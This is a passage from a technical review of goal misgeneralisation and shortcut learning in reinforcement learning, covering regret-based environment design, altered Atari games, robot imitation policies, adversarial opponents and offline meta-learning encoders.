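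The partner bot was already part of an existing training set-up and was not put there to cause this failure. Shah and colleagues built many of their other examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, and they acknowledge that such examples reveal little about how likely it is in practice. In one of these, Monster Gridworld, an agent trained on short episodes learns to collect shields against monsters and, in longer episodes, keeps collecting them after the monsters are gone. On the AI Alignment Forum page *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, Kaufmann asked how much adjustment the examples had needed. Rohin Shah replied from memory that the partner-bot example had needed none, but that the team had adjusted Monster Gridworld quite a bit before getting clean results.

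Shah and colleagues suggest estimating how common goal misgeneralisation is by taking features that stayed fixed in training, varying them at test time and counting how many lead to it.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation more mathematically, by comparing two explanations of a policy's behaviour. Either the policy is pursuing some reward function, or it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule without optimising anything. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and its behaviour is, on average, more probable under the goal-directed explanation. In a small grid world, they calculated the probability that a policy was goal-directed, starting from even odds. It was 99.99% for a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location and 6.7% for one that got stuck when it started somewhere new. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments,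 and it requires a prior over possible goals.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that this definition formally defines goal-directedness but not low reward. The threshold for low reward matters in CoinRun, where a policy that ignores the coin still collects it more than half the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how far a policy falls short of the best possible return.

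### Distinguishing levels and the two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each task variant a level and compare two reward functions on it, the true goal and a proxy goal. The agent trains only on the true goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. When the coin is at the end of the level, the best way to reach the end is also the best way to reach the coin, so a policy that is optimal for reaching the end loses no reward in training.

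A level is distinguishing by a margin C if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return for the true goal. Other policies that are optimal for the proxy may still do well on the true goal, for example because the coin lies on their path.

In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is α close to 0 and β close to 1, where the agent hardly ever encounters evidence against the proxy before deployment.

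Standard training aims for the highest expected return on the training distribution. Since training is never perfect, the analysis allows any policy whose return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is within a small error ε of the best. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, some policy within this error is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best return for the true goal.

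The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy optimally in every level, and in distinguishing levels it does so in a way that costs more than C. Its losses on the true goal are then:

Training: (1 − α) × 0 + α × (at most 1) ≤ α ≤ ε

Deployment: (1 − β) × 0 + β × (more than C) > βC

Suppose 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, and the margin is 0.5. The policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the allowed error of 0.01, but it loses more than 0.45 in deployment. This is a tolerated shortcut, like following the floor colour despite having a perfect reading.

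Whether training finds the bad policy depends on which rules the network and algorithm learn most easily, which the theorem leaves out. The theorem also does not imply that an α slightly above ε is safe. A policy that loses more than C in every distinguishing level loses more than αC on average, so limiting the average loss to ε is certain to exclude it only if αC is at least ε. If the margin C is 0.5, α must be at least twice ε.

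The alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret. For each policy, an imaginary adversary chooses the distribution of levels on which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. Training then looks for the policy whose worst case is least bad:

minimise over π: maximum over Λ of G(π, Λ)

Here, Λ is any distribution over the available levels and G(π, Λ) is the policy's expected regret on it. The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever α and β are.

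The policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle act optimally in all of them. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every distribution, including the deployment distribution. The same bound holds in every individual level, because the adversary can choose a distribution that contains only that level. Such a policy can therefore pursue the proxy only where doing so adds no more than ε of regret.

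The same error ε can therefore allow a much larger loss under ordinary training than under minimax regret. With ordinary training, a policy that is optimal in non-distinguishing levels can lose up to ε/α on average in the distinguishing ones. If ε is 0.005 and α is 1%, that is half the maximum return. With minimax regret, the loss is at most 0.005. The comparison is not entirely even, because ordinary training uses a fixed distribution of levels, while the adversary can choose any level in the space. It may also be harder to get within 0.005 of the optimum for one objective than for the other.

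Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that a policy within ε of the best return on every possible distribution must be within ε of the minimum worst-case regret. If the adversary is only approximately optimal, its error adds to the bound.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see everything relevant about the level, because conflict states then make some regret unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes how learning then stagnates. Once the agent reaches the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent cannot improve, even if it could still improve on others. The paper proposes a refined objective, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a similar change would address the weakness in their theorem.

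An adversary that looked for low returns would do worse than one that maximises regret, because it would choose impossible levels, such as a maze whose goal is walled off, where every policy scores zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a maze environment, for most training distributions about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, and the agents failed even at ordinary levels. Regret is zero in an unsolvable level, so maximising regret does not favour such levels.

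The account assumes that agents can train in distinguishing levels once these are found, and that the reward in those levels is correct. It does not assume that anyone knows the proxy beforehand. A simulator can often meet the first assumption, but the second is harder to meet when the reward comes from human judgement. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained on an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. Predicting the correct label and predicting what the engineer would say are both optimal in training, and they differ only where the engineer would be wrong. If the engineer also labelled those cases, more training on them would favour the proxy, and an adversary that calculated regret from those labels would not detect the problem.

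### How many counterexamples domain randomisation needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three simulated mazes based on environments from Langosco and colleagues. In each maze, a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls and sees the whole grid. The researchers varied α from one distinguishing level in 100,000 to one in ten. They also trained some agents without distinguishing levels and others only on distinguishing levels.

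| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share of distinguishing levels domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
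| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The last environment fits the definitions only approximately. Each chest uses up a key, so the mouse loses little by collecting keys eagerly when they are scarce. When there are ten keys for three chests, it wastes time on keys it cannot use.

Domain randomisation, the standard method, draws new training levels from a fixed distribution throughout training. In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, agents trained this way misgeneralised unless at least about 10% of their levels were distinguishing. With smaller shares, they still did well in ordinary levels and scored well on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they did not lack skill. Only this share changed between these runs, which is good evidence that the scarcity of counterexamples caused the failure.

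The agents misgeneralised even after training on thousands of counterexamples. Training in Cheese in the Corner lasted 200 million steps, in batches that gave each level 128 steps, or about 1.6 million levels in total. With α at 1%, some 16,000 of those levels were generated with the cheese placed at random. They made up too little of the training signal to outweigh a rule that worked in the other 99%.

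In Cheese on a Dish, agents with α at 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralising when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the theory, since longer training should reduce ε. But with even fewer distinguishing levels, domain randomisation after 1.5 billion steps still did not match most of the regret-based methods after 200 million.

The thresholds also depend on how easily the network can extract the cue. Cheese and dish play the same role in the maze, so the experimenters made the dish more prominent by repeating its position in six input channels, while the cheese had only one. When the dish also had only one channel, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small values of α, but it became much less robust as channels were added. The 1% figure therefore partly reflects how strongly the designers emphasised the dish, and there's no reason to expect 1%, 2% or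 10% to be enough in another task.

The kind of counterexample also matters. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top-right corner. Agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often not exactly in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a similar test, placing the cheese within a limited distance of the corner in the distinguishing levels. Agents trained with domain randomisation did badly when the cheese could be anywhere, whatever the size of the training region.

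### Searching for levels with high regret

Regret-based environment design is meant to increase the share of useful levels during training. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes the general approach as a game in which a teacher chooses levels for a student agent. Domain randomisation is the special case where the teacher has no preference between levels. In the methods tested here, the teacher prefers levels where the student's regret is high.

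The simpler method, robust prioritised level replay (PLR), keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It alternates at random between two operations:

1. It samples new levels from the training distribution, runs the current policy on them and estimates its regret. The levels with the highest estimates go into the store. The policy does not learn from these runs.
2. It draws levels from the store, trains the policy on them and updates their regret estimates.

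Suppose the mouse has learned to go to the corner. In most sampled levels, its regret is close to zero because the cheese is there. In the rare level with the cheese elsewhere, its regret is high, so PLR keeps that level and trains on it repeatedly. A level that is one in a thousand samples can therefore make up a much larger share of the training. As the mouse learns to find the cheese there, its regret falls and PLR trains more on other levels.

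After training on stored levels, ACCEL (short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels") also makes random changes to them and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret. In the main experiments, these edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting position or, in Keys and Chests, individual keys and chests. They could not separate the cheese from the corner or the dish, or change the number of keys and chests. ACCEL could therefore make many variations of a distinguishing level it had already found, but it could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

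In Cheese in the Corner, both methods learned the intended goal with α at 1%, a tenth of what domain randomisation needed, and some versions did so with even fewer distinguishing levels. In all three environments, regret-based training worked at some values of α where domain randomisation failed. It took nearly twice as long because estimating regret requires extra episodes. However, the longer runs in Cheese on a Dish suggest that extra time alone doesn't explain the advantage.

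Still, the methods fell well short of the second theorem, which does not depend on α. Each misgeneralised below some threshold, except the strongest version, which failed only when there were no distinguishing levels. When levels are sampled at random, very rare ones may not turn up often enough for the teacher to exploit them. When the experimenters moved the cheese to 122 positions in the same maze, some trained policies did badly at isolated positions.

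### When the regret estimate is wrong

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown. The experiments compared two methods. The practical estimator subtracts the current policy's average return from the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. The other, which the paper calls an oracle, calculates the best possible return with a graph algorithm written for each environment. In Keys and Chests, the algorithm compares 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and opening chests.

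ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000, but with the practical estimator it did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests. The estimator works poorly there because the agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance in a level with few chests.

For example, suppose the mouse spends most of its time gathering keys and has never opened more than one of the three chests in a level. The estimator then uses one chest as the best possible result and estimates the mouse's regret as near zero, although the true regret is close to two chests. As a result, PLR or ACCEL may discard the level that would have corrected the habit. In a maze with a single piece of cheese, one lucky episode achieves almost the full return, so the estimate is much easier to correct.

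Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility made the problem worse. ACCEL makes new levels from those the estimator ranks highly, so a biased ranking affects both which levels it keeps and which it creates. The same bias affected PLR less. Domain randomisation does not use regret estimates, so it continued to draw distinguishing levels at their original rate.

This weakness is a particular problem for finding shortcuts. The more completely a policy follows the proxy, the less often it comes across the reward it is missing, and the smaller its estimated regret may be. The theorem assumes the adversary has access to what a better policy could achieve, but in practice regret is estimated only from what the agent has already done.

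Researchers are still working on better ways of choosing levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) studies how to approximate regret. It restates the ideal result that, under certain conditions on the rewards, if the student and teacher reach equilibrium in the regret game, the student can solve every solvable level. *Dreaming in Code* calls exact regret intractable in complex environments and instead chooses levels by learnability, which favours those the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation. Learnability might help when an agent sometimes reaches the true goal by accident, but a level that the proxy policy never solves would get a low score, as it does with the practical regret estimator.

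If the training distribution contains no distinguishing levels, PLR cannot find any, but ACCEL can create them if its edits are broad enough. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels even when α was zero, with either estimator. This method doesn't require anyone to identify the proxy, but the relevant feature must be editable. If a level generator cannot move the coin away from the wall, no search method will find a level that separates them.

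In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Nguyen, Danesh and colleagues (2024) explore letting an agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations when it cannot train on levels that distinguish the intended goal from the cue. The agent then needs a way to recognise these situations. In CoinRun, the critic's value estimates would have been little use for this, since they were nearly the same with or without the coin.

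## Trained agents tested after a suspected cue is changed: games, robots and hostile opponents

In the maze experiments, the researchers chose the cue and how often it would fail. Most agents come from ordinary training, and nobody knows beforehand which cues they have learned. One way to find out is to change a feature that should not affect how to play, then compare the trained agent's scores before and after the change, without training it further.

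These tests change a cue that nobody planted in training, so they give better evidence about ordinary training than experiments with planted cues do, but weaker evidence about causes. If the score drops, the agent may have relied on the changed feature, but the change may also have made the game harder or produced images that the network cannot process.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the game controls the agent's opponent. To return the ball, the agent must move its paddle to the height at which the ball will arrive. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents can do this by watching the opponent. The opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's.

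An agent played at random for 100,000 frames, and both heights were recorded in every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation between the two heights was 99.6%. Because the agent acted at random, this correlation comes from the game's program rather than a trained policy's behavior, so it is not a case of policy confounding.

Delfosse and colleagues found this shortcut without looking for it. They had built agents whose decisions a person can read as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on named quantities. In one Pong position, the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers suggest that the paddle may be the more reliable signal because the ball flickers on the screen.

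They then tested the trained agents with the opponent still playing but its paddle invisible, so the ball moved as before. With the opponent visible, a standard image-based network trained with PPO had scored 16.4 and the decision-tree agents 17.2, compared with 14.6 for a human and −20.7 for random play. With the opponent hidden, both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. DQN agents had similar drops.

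In another version, the "lazy enemy", the opponent stays still after returning the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that overwrites the opponent's vertical position in the game's memory with its previous value whenever the ball is heading towards the agent. Both paddles and the ball remain visible, but the opponent's position now shows where the ball was when the opponent hit it. A policy that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent will therefore move to different places, so this version can tell them apart. The average score of the paper's PPO agents dropped from 18 to −15 in this version.

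Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had not revealed the problem. For the Pong agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like sensible play because a good player might watch the opponent to aim away from it. The maps correctly showed that the opponent mattered to the agent, but they did not show whether the agent used the opponent's position to aim past it or to locate the ball.

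### Removing the opponent from the policy's inputs

The decision-tree agents use a concept bottleneck, a stage that reduces the picture to a list of named quantities before the policy chooses an action. Delfosse and colleagues build the policy in stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects in the last few frames, with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. A set of fixed functions calculates relations between them, such as the distance between the ball and a paddle.
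3. A small neural network, trained with PPO, chooses an action from these quantities.
4. After training, another algorithm approximates the network with a decision tree.

The picture can affect the action only through the list, so if a person deletes the opponent from the list before training, the policy cannot use the opponent's position, however strongly it correlates with the ball's. Reliably deleting the opponent from an image is much harder, because a network can detect traces of it in many pixels.

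Agents trained without the opponent in their inputs played well both in ordinary Pong and when the opponent was invisible. They won by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach, which did not require seeing it. In the ordinary game, they scored 17.5, about the same as the 17.2 scored by agents with the full list of inputs. The researchers also removed other inputs, such as colours, and some redundant actions, which may have affected the comparison. Still, the result suggests that relying on the opponent's position neither helped nor hurt the agents' reward in training, much like following the floor colour when a perfect reading is available.

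In a separate experiment, Delfosse and colleagues gave agents extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball. They did this to help the agents learn faster, since an agent playing at random waits about 2,200 steps for its first point. Agents trained with this reward did not rely on the opponent either.

Both remedies require a person who knows which features matter. That is easy in Pong, but harder in a game where an object matters only some of the time. The bottleneck also needs a good object extractor, and the one in these experiments read positions almost perfectly from the game's memory. To simulate a worse extractor, the researchers made it miss 5% of objects and added small random errors to the positions. Agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree learned about as well with these errors as without them in every game tested except Kangaroo. A list of objects also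 omits useful information, such as the maze layout in Ms. Pac-Man.

### Simplified Atari games

Delfosse and colleagues examined Pong closely because a decision tree had pointed to the problem. Blüml and colleagues looked for similar failures across 17 Atari games, using 32 altered versions. Most of these were easier than the original or differed only in appearance. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken must cross a busy road, one altered version stops all the cars.

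They tested six algorithms that learn from images: DQN, three of its relatives (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of the game at once. Other researchers had trained and published most of the agents. All the image-based agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. The table gives their average scores after discarding the highest and lowest quarters.

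| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stays still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: agent's boxer coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all blocks coloured red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
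| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies held still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Every algorithm did worse overall on the altered games, although some changes had little effect or raised the score. IMPALA was the most robust of the image-based agents. Its average across the altered games stayed above that of expert human players, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues examined most closely.

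In Pong, IMPALA lost only a few points. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its varied data, smoother updates and off-policy correction, which adjusts for data from slightly older policies, may help it generalise. They did not test these explanations separately, and IMPALA also used a different network. Training on older data cannot fully explain the result, because DQN does that too and its Pong score collapsed. A large replay buffer protected DQN in the T-Maze, where earlier policies had taken other paths. In Pong, the opponent follows the ball whatever the agent does, so the buffer offers no such protection.

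For comparison, about 130 people played the 15 games online, with at least eight per game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, then played one altered version for 15 minutes. On the altered versions, average scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. Even in Ms. Pac-Man, people's scores fell by a smaller proportion than the agents' did.

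The human results make it unlikely that the altered games were harder in general, but people's gains may exaggerate how well they adapt. Everyone played the altered version last, so they had more practice by then, though they may also have been more tired. They were beginners, with more room to improve than agents that already played the original well. The comparison is stronger evidence about the games' difficulty than about how human and machine intelligence differ.

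Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about objects, including the decision-tree agents from the Pong study. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, as expected, because their inputs either leave out colour or separate objects from their appearance. The decision-tree agents had the smallest overall drop in performance, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game worked still caused large drops in the object-based agents' performance. A policy given the positions of the right objects can still fail to learn the right relations between them, as happened with the unguided Pong trees.

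### Altered games and unfamiliar inputs

Any altered game lies outside the training distribution, so a low score may show only that neural networks cope badly with unfamiliar inputs. Blüml and colleagues accept that this is a problem for earlier tests that made games harder. They simplify the games instead, arguing that an agent that had learned the intended skill should do at least as well when the task gets easier.

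A modified game can be easier for a person and still produce images that the network has never had to process. People know from experience outside the game that changing a boxer's shorts to red doesn't make him a different boxer, but nothing in the agent's training distinguished the boxer from its colour. If the agent's score falls when the colour changes, it has failed to generalise and evidently depended on colour in some way. However, the score doesn't show whether the agent was using colour to choose actions or could no longer find its boxer.

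Colouring all the blocks in Breakout red changed a large part of the screen but hardly affected the PPO agent, while colouring only the paddle and ball reduced its score from 391 to 4. The effect depended on which objects changed, so a general intolerance of new images does not explain it. It is still unclear exactly how the agent used the colour of the paddle and ball.

The evidence for Pong is better because it includes more than a drop in score. The decision tree identified the relation the agent was using, and the correlation explains why that relation worked in training. The lazy enemy test keeps all the objects visible and changes only how the opponent moves, so a missing paddle cannot explain the failure there. Agents that could not use the opponent's position continued to play well when it was hidden. It would be hard to explain all these results by unfamiliar images alone.

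The same test can mislead in the game Kangaroo. The player controls a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but according to Delfosse and colleagues, punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe, but it also removes the points the agent had learned to collect. A score of zero may therefore reflect a badly chosen reward instead of a spurious cue. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, their decision-tree agents completed the level.

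A drop in score is therefore a reason to investigate further. Recording which wrong action the agent takes would help identify the cue. For example, moving to the opponent's height when the ball is elsewhere is much more specific evidence than a miss alone.

### Robot policies trained on demonstrations

Robot policies can show whether similar shortcuts occur outside games, but most of the evidence comes from imitation learning, where a policy learns to reproduce actions that people have demonstrated, without reward or exploration. Correlations in the demonstrations can mislead such a policy much as correlations in training levels can mislead a reinforcement learning agent. However, an imitation learner cannot discover during training that a cue is wrong by trying something else, so its failure rates do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning.

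Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. In simulation, they told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different sub-datasets. Like the policy that ignored new instructions in a familiar scene, these policies attempted a different task from training instead of the one they were given.

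Xing and colleagues trace the problem to how people collect robot data. Each laboratory tends to record a few tasks with the same cameras in the same room, so its sub-dataset contains little variety and looks unlike those from other laboratories. The background or viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from, and so which tasks are likely.

They formalise this with a dataset made of two equally large parts. As in the definition of the ideal policy, u determines the right action and v does not. Here, u might be the target object and v the viewpoint. Within each part, u and v are independent. If the two parts have no objects or viewpoints in common, the normalised mutual information between u and v is

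Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

This measure is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each completely determines the other. C is the sum of four entropies, one for each factor in each part. Entropy measures variety in bits. It is 0 for a single value, 1 for two equally likely values and 2 for four equally likely values.

If each part has one object and one viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1, because the viewpoint reveals the object. If each part has four equally likely objects and four equally likely viewpoints, C is 8 and Ī falls to one third. The viewpoint is still correlated with the object, because it reveals which part an episode belongs to and so narrows eight possible objects to four. Variety within each part makes the cue less informative relative to the information the policy needs, but the correlation disappears only if the two parts overlap.

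A second result gives an upper bound on Ī that falls as the parts share more values and reaches zero when they share all of them. In general, however, sharing values is not enough, because the values also need to appear in similar proportions. Suppose both parts contain the same two objects and the same two viewpoints, but the first uses object A and viewpoint A 99% of the time each, while the second uses object B and viewpoint B 99% of the time each. The object and viewpoint then match in about 98% of all episodes.

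To test the theory, Xing and colleagues correlated viewpoints with object positions in a simulator, then swapped the pairings at test. Policies generally relied less on the shortcut when each part of the training data was more varied or when the parts differed less from each other. In some conditions, policies went from never succeeding on the swapped pairings to succeeding some of the time. But a policy without language input did not benefit from more varied object positions.

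More varied viewpoints made one policy generalize worse when they introduced a new correlation. When the number of viewpoints was increased from two to ten, with a separate viewpoint for each task, the policy's success on new combinations fell to zero.

They also fine-tuned π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, on two tasks for a real robot arm, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When the viewpoints were swapped, the policy succeeded in only 20% of trials. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised this to 75%. The third object gave the two tasks' data something in common, although each original object still appeared from only one viewpoint. Using an image-generation model to create the missing views instead raised success from 20% to 55%. Human assessors also scored how much the robot followed the shortcut. The score was 0.6 without the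 added data, 0.15 with the generated views and 0 with the third object.

These experiments show that such a correlation can cause the failure even in a policy with extensive earlier training. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not identify which correlations matter most in Open X-Embodiment.

### Finding the demonstrations that cause failures

If no one knows which cue a policy has learned, its failures can help locate the training data responsible. *CUPID* (2025) tested this on a robot arm that had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if the book was free and vertically if another book lay on top of it. The training data contained equal numbers of each movement, but horizontal pulls occurred more often against a white background and vertical pulls against another colour.

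All tests used a white background. The robot often pulled horizontally even when another book was on top, which made that book fall. It succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%).

To find the harmful demonstrations, *CUPID* adapts influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, gives the standard formula for the influence of an example z on some measure f of the model's behaviour:

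influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Here, θ is the model's parameters and ℓ is its error on the example. The last term gives the direction in which changing the parameters increases this error, and the minus sign reverses it to fit the example better. H describes how the total training error curves around the current parameters, and thus how much changing them would raise the error on the rest of the data. The first gradient converts the resulting change in parameters into a change in f. Using this formula avoids retraining the model once for every example.

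For a robot, the natural choice of f is its success rate, but this depends on physical events that the policy's equations do not describe. *CUPID* gets around this with a standard method from policy-gradient learning. It first estimates how much each demonstrated step influenced the probability of each action in a test trial. It then adds these influences together, weighting them by the outcome:

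influence of a demonstration = average over trials of (R / L) × (sum of its influences on the trial's actions)

R is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and L is the number of steps in the trial. A demonstration therefore tends to get a negative score if it made the actions in failed trials more likely, and a positive score if it contributed to successful trials.

On the bookshelf task, the method linked the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against the white background. After it removed the demonstrations with the worst scores, the remaining data were more balanced and the new policy succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%). The samples are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 10 successes.

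Other ways of choosing demonstrations were less effective. One trained a classifier to distinguish states in successful trials from states in failed ones. The classifier appeared to treat the stacked book as the cause of failure, because failures were associated with the book while the white background was present in every trial. The stacked book did make horizontal pulls fail, but the robot chose those pulls because of the background. Another method, which favoured consistent, predictable demonstrations, kept too many horizontal pulls because they varied less than vertical ones, and it brought almost no improvement.

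The approach does not require anyone to name the cue beforehand, but someone has to test the policy in conditions where the cue misleads it. If horizontal pulls worked in every trial, demonstrations of them would get good scores. Agia also notes that calculating the influences for a full dataset takes about as much compute as training the policy. The method scores demonstrations one at a time, so it can miss effects that depend on which other demonstrations remain in the dataset.

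### Opponents that control what the agent sees

The opponent in Pong is programmed to follow the ball, but a hostile opponent can choose its behaviour to exploit the agent's policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied this in contests between simulated robots, using reinforcement learning to train an opponent against an already trained agent that was left unchanged. In a game where the agent had to run past the opponent to a finishing line, the new opponent won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal one. It never stood up, and won by lying on the ground in positions that made the runner lose its balance.

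The researchers then hid the opponent by replacing its real position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner did much better against the hostile opponent, which suggests that the opponent had been winning mainly by affecting what the runner observed, not by blocking it. In Pong, by contrast, hiding the opponent ruined the agent's play.

However, the runner did worse against normal opponents when it could not see them, so their position was useful information that a hostile opponent could manipulate, not a spurious cue. The hostile opponent also produced unusual activity in the runner's network, which fits a failure on unfamiliar inputs better than a shortcut learned in ordinary play. Hiding the opponent's position from the runner would be a poor defence because the runner normally needs that information.

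Further training against the hostile opponent protected the runner from that opponent, but the researchers could then train another one that beat it. Later work found a similar pattern in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes trained opponents that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at settings where it normally plays better than any human. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on positions from known attacks, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the earlier attacks, but newly trained opponents defeated all three.

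## Policies that infer the task from stored data: mistaking the data collector for the task

In the robot datasets, the camera angle could reveal which laboratory had recorded an episode, and so which task was likely. If the policy that collected the data was already good at the task, the recorded actions alone often reveal the task too. A network that learns to recognise tasks from such data may learn to recognise the policy that collected it instead, and then misidentifies the task when a different policy collects the data.

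The problem arises in offline meta-reinforcement learning, which uses stored data from many tasks to train an agent that can adapt quickly to a new one. The agent can't try anything out during training. The usual method has four steps:

1. In each training task, a behaviour policy acts and a program records its transitions. A transition (s, a, r, s′) consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state.
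2. A context encoder turns a batch of transitions into z, a short list of numbers that should summarise the task.
3. An offline learning algorithm trains a policy π(a | s, z), which chooses actions from the current state and z.
4. In a new task, some policy collects a fresh batch of transitions. The encoder computes z from it, and the trained policy acts on z without further training.

Papers in this field usually call the batch "the context", but "context data" is clearer because the batch is only evidence about the context, such as a goal's position.

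One common encoder, FOCAL, learns by comparing pairs of batches i and j:

Same dataset: loss = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

Different datasets: loss = β / (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ⁿ + ε)

The first loss pulls summaries of the same dataset together, and the second pushes summaries of different datasets apart. The constants β and n set the strength of the push, and ε prevents division by zero. The encoder can use any difference between the datasets to separate them, including a difference in which policy collected them. Yuan and Lu (2022), in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, give the example of an agent that has to reach a goal on a 2D plane. If the policy that collects the data always heads for the goal, FOCAL's encoder can identify each task from where that policy went, without using the rewards.

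### An example with two directions

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in the east or the west, and the behaviour policy steps towards it 90% of the time. Each step earns a reward of either 1 or 0. The probability of earning 1 is 0.7 for a step towards the goal and 0.3 for a step away from it.

In the training data, a step east is nine times as likely when the goal is in the east, so it gives odds of 9 to 1. The reward for the step gives odds of only 7 to 3. An encoder that made the best possible use of the training data would combine both kinds of evidence over all the steps:

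P(task | data) ∝ P(task) × product over steps of [π_task(a | s) × P(r, s′ | s, a, task)]

Here π_task is the behaviour policy that collected the data for that task.

At test, the goal is in the west. The agent has no data about the goal yet, so it explores by taking five steps east, one of which earns a reward. The rewards favour west by (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, so an encoder that used only rewards would assign west a probability of 93%. But the five actions favour east by 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1. Together, the evidence appears to favour east by about 4,650 to 1, so the policy goes east. Further experience makes the error worse, because each additional step east multiplies the odds for east by 9, while the reward outcome can divide them by at most 7/3.

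The calculation would be correct if the old behaviour policy had taken those steps. But the exploring agent took them without knowing where the goal was, so its direction is no evidence about the goal. In this example, training favours the shortcut because direction identifies the task better than a single reward does. If the rewards were noise-free, one step would identify the task and direction would add nothing, but the encoder might still use direction because it is easy to extract.

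### What z should depend on

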